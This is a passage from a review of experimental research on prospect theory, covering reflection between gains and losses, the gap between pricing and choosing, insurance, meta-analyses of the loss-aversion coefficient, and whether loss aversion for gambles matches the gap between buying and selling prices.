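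John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker made this point in 1980 and then tested individuals directly in three experiments, which Schneider and Lopes (1985) describe in *Reflection in Preferences for Multioutcome Lotteries*. People chose between a gamble and a sure amount equal to its expected value, once for gains and once for losses. Preferences reversed significantly in only 7 of 28 problems. When individuals reversed, they usually went from caution with gains to gambling with losses, as prospect theory predicts for likely outcomes. But they were just as likely to do so at low probabilities, where the theory predicts the opposite because people overweight small probabilities.

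The third experiment had more than 200 people. In all three problems, over half of them reversed their individual preference, although the majority preference reversed in only one. Hershey and Schoemaker also asked people for their reasons. The half who gave reasons tended to mention different features of a gamble for gains than for losses, so they do not seem to have been applying the same rule with the sign changed.

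Sandra Schneider and Lola Lopes wanted to know whether reflection extends to gambles with many outcomes, which are more common in life than gambles with two. They made nine lotteries, each with 100 tickets, 10 to 23 different prizes, and an average prize of $100. Adding a sure $100 as a tenth option gave 45 possible pairs. They recruited 30 students who had always preferred a sure gain in an earlier survey and 30 who had rarely or never done so. Each student saw every pair three times as gains and three times as losses. At the end, the students drew tickets for a hundredth of the stated amounts.

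Only 14 of the 60 students showed a significant tendency to reverse their preferences between gains and losses, and 23 leaned towards the same lotteries for both. The cautious students avoided risk with gains but did not consistently seek it with losses. The bold students sought risk with losses but had no consistent attitude to risk with gains.

Mixing such people can make reversals look more common than they are. Suppose that half of a sample avoids every gamble on gains and splits evenly on losses, while the other half takes every gamble on losses and splits evenly on gains. Three-quarters will be cautious with gains and three-quarters will gamble on losses, but only half will have reversed. Schneider and Lopes deliberately recruited from the extremes, so we can't use their figures to estimate how common each type is. According to Oliver's review, Manel Baucells and Antonio Villasís pooled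 several experiments with middling probabilities and found that 47% of people were risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses.

When the students did reverse, one of the options usually involved something certain. The ten options included the sure $100 and two lotteries with a guaranteed minimum prize. Among the cautious students, most reversed in 13 of the 24 pairs where one of these three was the safer option, but in only 1 of the other 21 pairs. Among the bold students, most reversed in just four pairs, all of which included a lottery with a guaranteed minimum.

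Changing gains to losses turns a guaranteed prize into an unavoidable loss, so these results agree with those of Payne and colleagues. People dislike an option that is certain to cost them something. When both options might cost nothing, losses are much less likely to make people take risks. Eight of the 60 students also described a rule that would explain the effect of stake size. They said that they compared the largest possible losses, chose the lottery with the smaller one if the difference was large, and otherwise chose the lottery with the better chance of losing little or nothing.

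Schneider and Lopes also found that adding Kahneman and Tversky's decision weights made the predictions worse. This is a fair criticism of the 1979 theory but not of the 1992 version, in which the weights for a dozen small chances no longer add up to more than 1.

### Prices and choices

Harbaugh and colleagues found the fourfold pattern when people priced real gambles, but not when the same people chose between each gamble and its expected value. Students at the University of New Mexico each received $22 in one-dollar bills and considered gambles with either a chance of winning $20 or a chance of losing $20. To price a gamble, they stated the most they would pay to play it or avoid it, and the experimenters drew the actual price at random.

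The table compares the 32 students who priced first with the 64 who chose first.

| Gamble | Expected value | Average price | Risk seeking when pricing | Took the gamble when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $20 | $2 | $4.90 | 47% | 50% |
| 80% chance of winning $20 | $16 | $12.20 | 9% | 56% |
| 10% chance of losing $20 | −$2 | −$5.70 | 9% | 69% |
| 80% chance of losing $20 | −$16 | −$12.60 | 81% | 41% |

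Four-fifths of students offered less than the expected value of a likely loss when they named a price to avoid it, but most paid that amount when simply given the choice. For an unlikely loss, students were less willing to pay the expected value when choosing than when naming a price. About a third of the students who priced first showed all four parts of the pattern, compared with 4 of the 64 who chose first, the number expected from coin flips. Students later saw all their prices and choices side by side and could revise them, but the difference between pricing and choosing remained.

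Harbaugh and colleagues suspected that people price an unfamiliar gamble with a rule of thumb, starting about halfway between the best and worst outcomes and moving some way towards the likelier one. This would produce the fourfold pattern without any attitude to risk, much like the pull towards the middle in Oprea's experiment with boxes. The students' prices support this idea, since they were similar for each gain and the matching loss. For gains, the two tasks also differed because pricing meant paying for a gamble that might win nothing. That difference can't explain the results for losses, where both tasks involved paying to escape the gamble.

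Choices close to an even split may reflect indifference, because a gamble and its expected value are nearly equally good to someone who cares little about risk at these stakes. The students were also risking money they had received minutes earlier. Harbaugh and colleagues inferred from the fourfold pattern in the prices that students regarded the $22 as their own, but this inference fails if the pattern came from a rule of thumb.

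Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider (2023), in *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking*, used lists of sure amounts, as Tversky and Kahneman had, and also presented each choice on those lists separately. The lists produced a clear fourfold pattern. When people saw the same choices one at a time, they avoided risk with unlikely gains and sought it with unlikely losses, the opposite of what the pattern requires.

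This result is a problem for prospect theory because the options were identical. It also matters for Williams's figures, because he probably asked for probabilities, and Bouchouicha and colleagues found that such questions give different answers from lists of sure amounts. Defenders of prospect theory could attribute the difference to a shifting reference point and loss aversion, but accounting for it this way required a different λ for every question.

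To test how far the pattern in prices extends, Oliver asked 60 postgraduates and university staff for the most they would pay to cancel an investment that might lose £100, £10,000 or £1 million. He also asked matching questions about gains. The next table gives the percentage who were risk seeking for the loss, among the 26 to 49 people in each comparison who were not risk neutral for either the gain or the loss.

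| Chance of loss | £100 | £10,000 | £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| 70% | 95 | 86 | 84 |
| 50% | 83 | 76 | 66 |
| 30% | 70 | 51 | 66 |
| 10% | 44 | 58 | 58 |

Almost everyone was risk seeking when facing a 90% chance of loss, even a loss of £1 million. In the Spanish experiment, however, gambling on a likely loss fell sharply at €90. Stake size therefore seems to matter much less when people price imaginary losses than when they choose between real ones. This may be partly because a postgraduate can't picture paying £900,000 for certain, and any lower answer counts as risk seeking. Participants knew that their answers would affect their earnings, but learned only afterwards that each question could pay them at most £1.

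Oliver also asked people about months of life instead of money. Reflection was strong when they named how many months would be as good as a risky treatment. It was much weaker when they chose between treatments, and remained significant only when the gain in life was short. The gap between pricing and choosing has therefore appeared in more than one laboratory and with outcomes other than money.

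### What the replications add

The original findings have nevertheless largely replicated. In the 19-country replication, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 1979 questions, converting the amounts into current local money and asking everyone all the questions. When they pooled the answers, 15 of the 16 majorities that had been significant in 1979 were significant again in the same direction. The questions asked for choices, not prices, so the contrast between the two methods can't fully explain risk seeking with losses.

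Of the effects measured in individual countries, 77% were smaller than the originals. Results also varied far more between questions than between countries. One question replicated in only 15% of countries and others in all of them, whereas the success rate within a country was never below 69%. The wording and numbers of a problem apparently affect the results more than where people live.

A replication of this kind rules out chance, or some peculiarity of Israeli students in the 1970s, as explanations for the original result. It can't show what people would do with their own money, because Ruggeri and colleagues kept the choices hypothetical. Studies with real payments have had mixed results. Oliver cites two that confirmed the fourfold pattern, by Carmela di Mauro and Anna Maffioletti in 2004 and by Peter Brooks and colleagues in 2014, and one by Michèle Cohen and colleagues in 1987 that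 did not find it consistently.

On balance, people will risk a likely loss to avoid a certain one when the money is imaginary or no more than a few euros. They also favor risk when asked to put a price on a likely loss, even a large one. The tendency is weak or absent when neither option is a certain loss, and the best real-money evidence suggests that most people choose the certain loss once tens of euros are at stake. No experiment has tested real losses the size of a month's income, so the most famous version of the claim rests on what people say they would do.

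Williams's second choice had a likely loss and a sure alternative, which favor risk seeking. It is therefore believable that his subjects would say they would gamble at such poor odds when the question was hypothetical, but their answers are a doubtful guide to what they would have done with $100 of their own money.

### Why people still buy insurance

Millions of people buy insurance, accepting a sure loss (the premium) to avoid a risky one, even though the premium is normally more than the expected loss. Prospect theory can reconcile this with risk seeking for losses because it predicts caution when a loss is unlikely, as most insured losses are. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $200,000 house has an expected loss of $200. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the house is worth insuring for up to about $880, because the small probability gets more than eight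 times its proper weight. These parameters come from much smaller stakes, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but a premium of $300 would be consistent with the theory.

Oliver describes an experiment by Chris Guthrie in which law students showed similar caution in a direct choice. Students who imagined being sued could pay $50 to settle or face a 1% chance of paying $5,000, and 84% settled. Among those who imagined suing, only 38% accepted $50 instead of a 1% chance of winning $5,000.

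Prospect theory has a harder time explaining why people in some experiments gamble on unlikely losses. If 69% of students would rather face a 10% chance of losing $20 than pay $2, overweighting of small probabilities can't be a general explanation for insurance. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that the form of the decision matters. A buyer choosing between two cars may take the one without a safety feature, but buy the same feature when the salesperson offers it as an extra with its own price. Stake size may be a better explanation. In the Spanish experiment, 86% of students gambled on a 20% chance of losing €3, but 83% paid €18 to avoid a 20% chance of losing €90. Insured losses are usually far larger than €90.

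Insurance against likely losses would be a better test, but little of it is sold. If customers are risk seeking for such losses, nobody can sell them a policy at a profit. But insurers have other reasons to avoid near-certain claims, such as the cost of processing them, so the lack of policies doesn't prove that people are risk seeking. Because such policies are rare, the insurance people buy mostly covers unlikely losses, for which both prospect theory and the standard account predict caution.

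## How much more do losses weigh than gains?

Loss aversion doesn't affect the decision to insure against a likely loss, because λ cancels out when every possible outcome is a loss. To measure loss aversion, researchers need gambles that can end in either a gain or a loss, and most researchers use coin tosses.

Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, gave 360 car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland a typical list of six coin tosses and asked which they would accept. In each toss, they could win €6 or lose an amount that rose from €2 to €7 over the list. If value is linear and probabilities are undistorted, a person should accept a toss whenever €6 is more than λ times the possible loss. The table shows what we can infer about someone who accepts the first two tosses and rejects the rest.

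| Possible loss | Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| €2 | Accept | λ is at most 3 |
| €3 | Accept | λ is at most 2 |
| €4 | Reject | λ is at least 1.5 |
| €5 | Reject | λ is at least 1.2 |
| €6 | Reject | λ is at least 1 |
| €7 | Reject | λ is at least 0.86 |

This person switches between €3 and €4, so λ is between 1.5 and 2. Mrkva and colleagues used the lowest value that fitted each person's answers, which here is 6/4, or 1.5. The average for the car buyers was 1.12, and 52% of them had a λ above 1.

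### How the assumptions change λ

The same switching point gives a different λ if value is curved or people distort probabilities. For someone who finds an even chance of winning G or losing L just acceptable, the 1992 version of prospect theory gives

λ = [w⁺(.5) / w⁻(.5)] × [G^α / L^β].

| Assumption | Wins 6 or loses 4 | Wins 100 or loses 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value, stated probabilities | 1.50 | 2.00 |
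| Exponents of .88, stated probabilities | 1.43 | 1.84 |
| Exponents of .88, 1992 probability weights | 1.32 | 1.71 |
| Exponents of .50, stated probabilities | 1.22 | 1.41 |

Curvature lowers λ because the extra dollars of gain that people demand are worth less to them than the first ones. The 1992 weights for a 50% chance of a gain and a 50% chance of a loss are nearly equal, so probability weighting matters little here, which is one reason researchers like coin tosses.

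The answer also depends on how loss aversion is defined. Kahneman and Tversky originally compared a loss of any size with a gain of the same size. Köbberling and Wakker's index compares only how steep the value curve is just below and just above zero. Suppose that every dollar lost counts as 1 unit, but a gain of x dollars is worth 100(1 − e^(−x/100)) units, so each extra dollar gained adds less. A gain of $6 is worth 5.8 units, $40 is worth 33 and $100 is worth 63. By the original definition, λ is 1.03 at $6, 1.21 at $40 and 1.58 at $100. By Köbberling and Wakker's index, this person has no loss aversion, because the curve is equally steep on both sides of zero.

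Ordinary risk aversion over wealth can also make a loss count for more than an equal gain. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022) work this out in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses* for a person whose utility is the square root of wealth. If this person has €1,000, losing €100 takes away 1.05 times as much utility as winning €100 adds. With only €100, the ratio is 2.4. A high λ from one list is therefore not enough to show that people especially dislike losses. Checking whether λ stays high when the stakes are small or the people are rich helps distinguish the two explanations.

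### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Two teams have combined the published estimates of λ and reached different averages. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, found a mean of about 1.96. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart found a mean of 1.31 in the version of their analysis that they circulated in 2018, before publishing it in 2024.

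| | Brown and colleagues | Walasek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Experiments, surveys and market data | Published experiments with mixed gambles and available raw data |
| Size | 607 estimates from 150 papers | 19 estimates from 17 papers |
| Method | Averaged the reported values | Refitted the data with a single model |
| Mean λ | 1.96 | 1.31 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10 | Lower confidence limit of 1.1 |

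Brown and colleagues looked for every empirical paper that estimated a loss aversion coefficient (λ), including studies of share prices and television game shows. They left out most comparisons of selling and buying prices because the researchers had not meant to estimate λ from them. Walasek and colleagues fitted one version of prospect theory, with the same curvature for gains and losses, to all their data. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) point out in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that only six of the 19 resulting estimates showed significant loss aversion.

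The result also depends on whether researchers report the mean or the median λ. If one person has a λ of 2 and another has a λ of 0.5, their attitudes are exact opposites, but their mean λ is 1.25. A few very loss-averse people can raise the mean much further, because λ has no upper limit and can't fall below zero. The 2021 working paper by Brown and colleagues includes 85 cases in which researchers reported both the mean and the median λ of the same people. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Brown and colleagues gave less weight to imprecise estimates, which removes some of this inflation but probably not all of it.

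Brown and colleagues also looked for signs that researchers had published only high values. Estimates of λ were about 0.27 lower in unpublished papers than in published ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, subtracting it leaves an average λ of about 1.7, so selective publication is unlikely to account for the gap between the two meta-analyses. The differences in study design that they recorded explained only 14% of the variation between estimates.

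Nobody has worked out how much of the gap comes from the choice of studies and how much from refitting the data. The smaller analysis has the cleaner method because all its estimates measure the same thing, but it has only 19 of them. If the 1.31 estimate is as precise as its lower limit suggests, both intervals exclude the 1992 figure of 2.25. Neither method can correct for experiments that push people towards rejecting bets, because averaging biased estimates doesn't remove the bias.

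### Loss tolerance in the general population

About half of the studies that Brown and colleagues counted used university samples. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) compared 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. The choices were for real money, though the adults received points that they could exchange for cash or gift cards.

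| | American adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Took an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12 over nothing | 60% | 28% |
| Took an even chance of $15 or nothing over a sure $5.90 | 39% | 49% |
| Had a λ below 1 | 57% | 32% |

Chapman and colleagues call people with a λ below 1 loss tolerant, because they give losses less weight than gains. Economists who tried to predict the answers in the first row expected 31% of the students and 30% of the adults to take the bet. They were almost right about the students, but their prediction for the adults was too low.

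To estimate each person's λ, a computer asked 20 questions, using the earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. People who kept accepting bets therefore saw some very unfavourable ones. Almost 40% of the adults accepted at least one bet in which they could lose more than twice what they could win. Chapman and colleagues also gave a shorter set of ten questions to these adults and to an earlier sample of 2,000 adults. Based on those questions, 47% of one sample and 55% of the other were classified as loss-tolerant. Among students, the shares were 22% and 16%.

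Carelessness may have added to the loss tolerance, since someone who chooses at random will accept half of all bad bets. But it doesn't explain why adults in the bottom third on a test of reasoning accepted 60% of the unfavourable mixed bets. They also accepted 74% of the favourable ones. In the top third, the figures were 35% and 65%.

Another concern is that Chapman and colleagues gave people points to cover any losses. If someone received $12 and added it to the outcomes of the first bet, the choice would be between a sure $12 and an even chance of $22 or nothing. People who mostly preferred a sure $5.90 to an even chance of $15 would be unlikely to take that gamble. But they could still have treated the points as money that didn't matter much, and the experiment can't fully rule this out.

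The answers seem to reflect lasting differences between people. When people repeated the ten questions about six months later, their two estimates of λ correlated at .38, and 71% of those who had been loss tolerant still were. Loss-tolerant people had also gambled more recently, kept a larger proportion of their financial assets in stocks and owned fewer financial assets overall. These relationships were modest, and they don't show whether loss tolerance leads to losses or comes from getting used to them.

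In an earlier survey of a general population, Hans-Martin von Gaudecker and colleagues reported a median λ of 2.38. However, none of the survey's 56 gambles had a negative expected value, so participants could not show strong loss tolerance.

### Conditions that produce apparent loss aversion

Some researchers argue that the usual experiments create much of the loss aversion they measure. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, identified six conditions that make people more likely to turn down bets with a possible loss:

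- Turning down the bet means leaving things as they are.
- The safer option also offers the best chance of ending up with a gain.
- The amounts are large numbers, even if they are worth little.
- The stakes are high.
- Other bets in the experiment are so attractive that a fair one looks poor.
- The experiment is long, gives no feedback and makes expected values hard to calculate.

They tested the first and third conditions together with 150 students in Israel, where a shekel is worth 100 agoras. Only 32% of students said they wanted to play a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 agoras (about $2.70), but 49% of the same students took it when they had to choose between it and a sure zero. Among students who saw the amount as 10 shekels, the shares were 53% and 52%. Asking whether students wanted to play therefore put them off only when the numbers were large. Loss aversion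 can't explain this, because the amount of money was the same each time.

These students were also risking money the experimenters had given them. Ert and Erev therefore tested another 72 students who earned money for their work in an unrelated experiment, so that they would be more likely to treat losses as real. Of them, 58% preferred an even chance of winning or losing 20 shekels to an even chance of winning or losing 10. Someone with a λ above 1 should have preferred the smaller bet.

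The fifth condition matters for lists like the one with €6 gains. Ert and Erev found that people looked loss averse when the bet with the same expected value as the alternative was among the worst on the list, but not when it was in the middle. On the €6 list, that bet is the second worst of six.

Eldad Yechiam has questioned the original evidence too. Lejarraga and Hertwig report that Yechiam concluded Kahneman and Tversky had read too much into early studies they cited for loss aversion, including Fishburn and Kochenberger's review of utility curves. On Yechiam's reading, these studies showed that people gave extra weight to very large losses but often not to smaller ones. Yechiam and Guy Hochman also reviewed 24 studies of bets with equal chances of winning or losing the same amount, and only four found that people made loss-averse choices.

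### Millionaires and other households

Mrkva and colleagues wrote partly in reply to such criticism. Besides the car buyers, they analysed four surveys of American households, covering 17,360 people. In three of the surveys, people said whether they would make an investment with an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. The fourth used gains of $20. About 4% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $100, and about 5% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $20. The median λ was 2 in every survey.

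More than 3,000 of these people were millionaires, who had little reason to fear losing $100. Only 22% of them would accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50, and their median λ was also 2. This is good evidence against the idea that people refuse such bets because the money matters to them, and against the idea that only students are loss averse. It doesn't address Ert and Erev's objection, because the millionaires saw the same list as everyone else and could leave things as they were by saying no.

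Mrkva and colleagues also found that loss aversion was stronger among older people and weaker among people with more education or investing experience. They suggested that people with less knowledge work out their preferences on the spot and tend to think of the possible loss first. The differences were small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation for age and for education. Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2021), in *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices*, also found more loss aversion among older people and less among educated people.

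Chapman and colleagues found the opposite for education, although both teams surveyed a cross-section of American adults. The teams' different types of bets might explain this. Someone who answers carelessly will reject good bets on a list where nearly every bet is favourable, and so look loss averse. In a series with many unfavourable bets, the same person will accept bad ones and look loss tolerant. If people with less education answer such questions less consistently, both results could occur even if people feel the same about losses regardless of education.

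### Small stakes and balanced lists

Zeif and Yechiam tested whether the list itself had produced Mrkva and colleagues' results. They noted that anyone who picked a switching point at random on the $100 list would have an expected λ above 3. They first repeated the original lists. They then used balanced lists, in which the possible losses extended about as far above the gain as below it, and showed the bets in random order. About 400 people took part in each experiment, and the bets were hypothetical except in the row marked as paid.

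| Gain | List | Accepted a loss equal to the gain | Mean λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Original | 23% | 1.46 |
| $6 | Balanced | 51% | 0.92 |
| $6 | Balanced, paid | 69% | 0.64 |
| $40 | Balanced | 35% | 1.16 |
| $100 | Original | 7% | 2.38 |
| $100 | Balanced, first experiment | 27% | 1.45 |
| $100 | Balanced, second experiment | 34% | 1.64 |

Half of the people who saw the original lists got the bets in random order instead of with steadily rising losses. Random order alone lowered the mean λ for $6 from 1.59 to 1.32, but it made no clear difference for $100. Calling the bet an investment instead of a lottery had no effect. In the experiment with $40 gains, people also considered smaller fair bets. Half accepted one for $20, and 64% accepted one for $10.

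A defender of loss aversion can object that a balanced list is not neutral, because someone who answers at random or switches in the middle will have a λ near 1 whatever they think of losses. Two results weaken this objection. The balanced lists still showed loss aversion at $100, so they don't force λ towards 1. And even among people given the bets from the original list, 53% of those who happened to see the fair $6 bet first, with nothing to compare it to, accepted it.

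The paid experiment is harder to interpret because Zeif and Yechiam gave people the $8 they could lose, which may be why λ fell so far below 1. The hypothetical $6 bets don't have this problem, and they suggest that people treat small gains and losses about equally.

These results conflict with the 1992 estimates, which imply that scaling a bet up or down doesn't change preferences, so λ should be as high at $6 as at $100. Mrkva and colleagues also found a lower average λ with gains of $20 than with gains of $100. Collins objects that prospect theory's loss aversion is not a tendency that appears only when a bet is large enough.

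The balanced lists give a pattern close to the earlier smooth-curve example, in which λ rose from 1.03 at $6 to 1.21 at $40 and 1.58 at $100 because each extra dollar of gain added less value. That curve can't be right in general, because no gain on it is worth more than 100 units, so a person would refuse to risk $100 on a coin toss for any prize. Rabin found this problem with using curvature alone to explain caution about modest bets. Something like loss aversion may therefore still be necessary at $100, even if it is weak or absent at $6.

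### Changing the range of amounts

Walasek and Stewart showed in 2015 that the other bets in an experiment can matter even more. They used a theory called decision by sampling, which holds that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have seen recently. A gain of £10 is larger than half of the gains if they are spread evenly from £0 to £20, but larger than only a quarter if they run to £40. People judge losses the same way, so if gains run to £40 and losses to £20, a £10 loss should seem larger than a £10 gain.

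In *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses*, Walasek and Stewart had people accept or reject a series of coin tosses. People looked loss averse when the gains had a wider range than the losses, and roughly neutral when the ranges were equal. When the losses had the wider range, λ fell below 1, meaning that losses weighed less than gains. Walasek and Stewart saw this as a challenge to the view that loss aversion is a stable trait.

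André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, found a flaw in the comparison. Each group had seen a different set of bets, and the 2015 analysis used all of them to estimate λ. When André and de Langhe used only the bets that every group had seen, the differences in λ disappeared.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, conceded this point but showed that the groups still differed greatly in how often they accepted the shared bets, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. Either a change in λ or a change in people's general readiness to accept bets could cause this. André and de Langhe had privately pointed to evidence for the second explanation. As the stakes on the shared bets rose, rejections increased at about the same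 rate in every group, which would be surprising if the groups weighed losses differently. In a further reply, *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data* (2021), André and de Langhe maintained that the flawed design could not reveal where loss aversion comes from.

André and de Langhe were right about λ, but the effect on acceptance still matters because it means researchers can't infer a person's loss aversion from how often they accept bets without considering which other bets that person saw.

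Walasek, Mullett and Stewart called it futile to estimate λ from risky choices. They split a large set of choices into random halves and estimated each person's λ separately from each half. Someone who ranked in the middle in one half could be among the most or least loss averse in the other. This is a serious problem for studies that compare individuals. However, the survey by Chapman and colleagues found a six-month correlation of .38, which suggests that questions designed to measure loss aversion can be somewhat more reliable.

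### The range that the evidence supports

The best estimate of the average λ is close to 1 for coin tosses of up to about $20, about 1.2 at $40 and about 1.5 at $100. These figures come mainly from online volunteers who answered hypothetical questions on balanced lists. Estimates of 2 or more at these stakes mostly come from lists of favourable bets or from averages raised by a few very cautious people, so 2 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

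Students are more loss averse than the general population when offered the same real bets of around $10. Roughly half of American adults appear to be loss tolerant at those stakes, though this share might be smaller if they were risking their own savings. A single λ for everyone would therefore be misleading even if researchers agreed on the average. None of these experiments involved losing thousands of dollars, and the rise in λ between $6 and $100 can't reliably be used to predict how it changes at larger stakes.

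Williams's first gamble had outcomes of 100 and implied a λ of 1.86 with the stated probabilities, or 1.40 with the 1992 weights. Both values are plausible for bets of that size, but they would poorly predict the same people's response to a bet of 5 or 10.

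## Do the same people show loss aversion for gambles and for goods?

If λ changes with the size of a bet, it may also change when people trade instead of betting. Similar averages for the two activities can't show that one trait causes both. Suppose that Anna has a λ of 1 for gambles and Ben has a λ of 3. If the same λ determines their prices, Anna should buy and sell a mug at the same price, and Ben should ask at least three times what he would pay. If Anna instead asked three times what she would pay and Ben's two prices were equal, the average λ for gambles and the average price ratio for mugs would still both be 2, but one trait couldn't explain both behaviors.

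To test whether the same people are loss averse for gambles and for goods, researchers need a buying price, a selling price and answers about mixed gambles from each person. Most experiments on the endowment effect don't collect both prices from the same person, because each participant only buys or only sells. If the good is a mug, a weak correlation between the price gap and loss aversion for gambles could also just mean that people have one λ for mugs and another for money. Lottery tickets allow a stricter test because the ticket, its price and the gambles all involve only money.

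### Car buyers and a toy car

Gächter and colleagues found a strong link between the two in a study of 660 people who had recently bought a car from the same German manufacturer. Interviewers met each person alone, at home or at a dealership, and paid them €50 plus any earnings from the experiment. The good was a toy car. People marked whether they would trade at each price from €0 to €10, and a roll of dice set the actual price.

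In the first experiment, with 300 people, sellers asked €5.79 on average and buyers offered €2.89. The other 360 people stated both prices, knowing that a sealed envelope would later reveal whether they owned the toy. Their averages were similar, at €5.52 for selling and €3.21 for buying, so stating both prices hardly affected the answers. The median person in this group asked 1.73 times what they would pay, and 82% asked more than they would pay.

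These 360 people were the same car buyers who answered Mrkva and colleagues' list of six coin tosses with a €6 gain.

| Coin tosses accepted | Average ratio of selling to buying price |
|---|---|
| All six | 1.05 |
| Losses up to €6 | 1.48 |
| Losses up to €5 | 2.03 |
| Losses up to €4 | 2.18 |
| Losses up to €3 | 2.51 |
| Loss of €2 only | 4.37 |
| None (six people) | 6.22 |

People who refused more tosses tended to have wider price gaps, as a single λ would imply. The rank correlation was .68 among the 281 people with usable answers to both tasks. It would be 1 if people ranked in exactly the same order on both tasks and about 0 if the two orders were unrelated. Gächter and colleagues argued that confusion about the pricing rule could not easily explain the correlation, because the coin tosses used no such rule.

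However, a general tendency to say no could explain this result. On all three lists, the cautious answer was to refuse to sell, to buy or to toss the coin. Someone who refuses readily will have a high selling price, a low buying price and an apparently high λ. In response to the inertia explanation, Gächter and colleagues argued that people didn't know whether they owned the toy when they stated their prices, so there was no clear status quo to keep. This is reasonable, but people could still have treated "no" as the safe answer.

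Gächter and colleagues also found that people who would pay €1 more for the toy car asked 57 cents more to sell it, and took this as further support for loss aversion. The support is weak, because under almost any theory people who like the toy car more will state higher prices both as buyers and as sellers.

### Lottery tickets in four surveys

Chapman and colleagues used lottery tickets in their four surveys of American adults. They surveyed 2,000 people in 2015, 1,465 of them again about six months later, and separate groups of 1,000 in 2016 and 2020. A typical ticket had an even chance of paying 10,000 points, worth about $10, or nothing. Everyone priced two tickets as a seller and as a buyer, taking one role near the start of the survey and the other near the end. The researchers paid participants based on one or two randomly chosen answers.

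On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it. About 58% of them asked more than they offered, 12% stated equal prices and 30% asked less. Someone who asked less than they offered for one ticket had a 65% chance of doing the same for the other, so carelessness alone doesn't explain these answers.

Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in three ways, and none of them showed the predicted positive correlation.

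| Measure of loss aversion | Correlation with the price ratio | After allowing for risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| λ from ten questions adapted to each person's answers | −.03 | −.03 |
| Largest loss accepted for an even chance of a fixed gain | −.07 | −.07 |
| Sure amount as good as an even chance of winning or losing the same sum | −.40 | −.21 |

Random errors in people's answers could hide a real link. For example, if two versions of each measure correlate at only .7, a true correlation of .5 between the traits will appear as .35. Chapman and colleagues asked most questions in two versions, which let them estimate and correct for these errors. The table shows corrected figures for the second and third measures, but they could not correct for errors in the first. Removing people who answered quickly or failed attention checks did not reveal a positive link either.

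They also looked for the link within groups defined by education, income, reasoning ability and other characteristics. Of 150 estimates, six were significantly positive at the 10% level and 20 were significantly negative. If there were no link in any group, about seven or eight should have been significantly positive by chance.

### Why the two prices should be related

Selling and buying prices for the same ticket were almost unrelated too, with a correlation of −.11 after correction for errors. This is a problem for the simplest versions of loss aversion and for the standard economic account, in which the two prices are nearly equal and so should rise and fall together.

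The next table shows what two of these versions imply for a ticket with an even chance of paying $10 or nothing, if the value of money is linear. One is Kőszegi and Rabin's model, with equal weight on the money itself and on comparisons with expectations. The other, by Ulrich Schmidt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, compares the seller's price with what the ticket would have paid in each case.

| λ | Buying price in both models | Selling price, Kőszegi and Rabin | Selling price, Schmidt and colleagues |
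|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 2.25 | $3.08 | $5.00 | $6.92 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $5.00 | $7.50 |

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, everyone should ask $5, but selling prices varied widely, and people who asked a high price tended to do so again six months later. In the other model, the two prices always add up to $10, so their correlation should be −1.

Curvature in the value of money can bring the correlation closer to zero. People for whom each extra dollar matters much less than the one before will state low prices as both buyers and sellers, which makes the correlation more positive. With the right mixture of curvature and loss aversion, the two effects cancel. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in an earlier version of the research, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, that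 such mixtures can produce almost any correlation. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't refute loss aversion by itself. But the cancellation would be a coincidence, and it wouldn't explain why people with a higher λ did not have wider price gaps.

### What each price was related to

Each price correlated strongly with answers to some of the six other questions about risk in the 2016 survey, so the prices were not just noise. Higher scores on these questions mean more risk aversion, so their correlations with both prices should be negative.

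| Question | Correlation with selling price | Correlation with buying price |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount as good as a draw from an urn | −.66 | .07 |
| Sure amount as good as an even chance of a large or small gain | −.66 | .04 |
| Sure amount as good as an even chance of an equal gain or loss | −.58 | .19 |
| Sure amount as good as an even chance of a large or small loss | −.27 | .30 |
| Prize that makes a gamble as good as a fixed sum | −.03 | −.45 |
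| Prize that makes one gamble as good as another | .12 | −.28 |

The first four questions hold the gamble fixed and vary the money, as when someone sells a ticket. The fifth varies the gamble instead, which is more like deciding what to buy with a fixed sum. Chapman and colleagues therefore adopted Sprenger's idea that people treat the fixed option as something they already have. On this view, people's attitude to risk when giving up a gamble is largely separate from their attitude when acquiring one.

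This would explain the odd −.40 in the earlier table. That measure of loss aversion resembles a selling question, so people who scored high on it also asked for low selling prices, which narrowed their price gaps.

The correlations are also evidence against loss aversion as the cause of low buying prices. If a dislike of losses kept buying prices down, the buying price should have correlated more strongly with the measure that varied the size of a possible loss than with the last two questions in the table, which involve no losses. But the correlation was −.18 for that measure, and −.45 and −.28 for the two questions.

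If Williams also fixed the sure amount, answers like his subjects' may be weak evidence of the price the same people would ask when selling a gamble.

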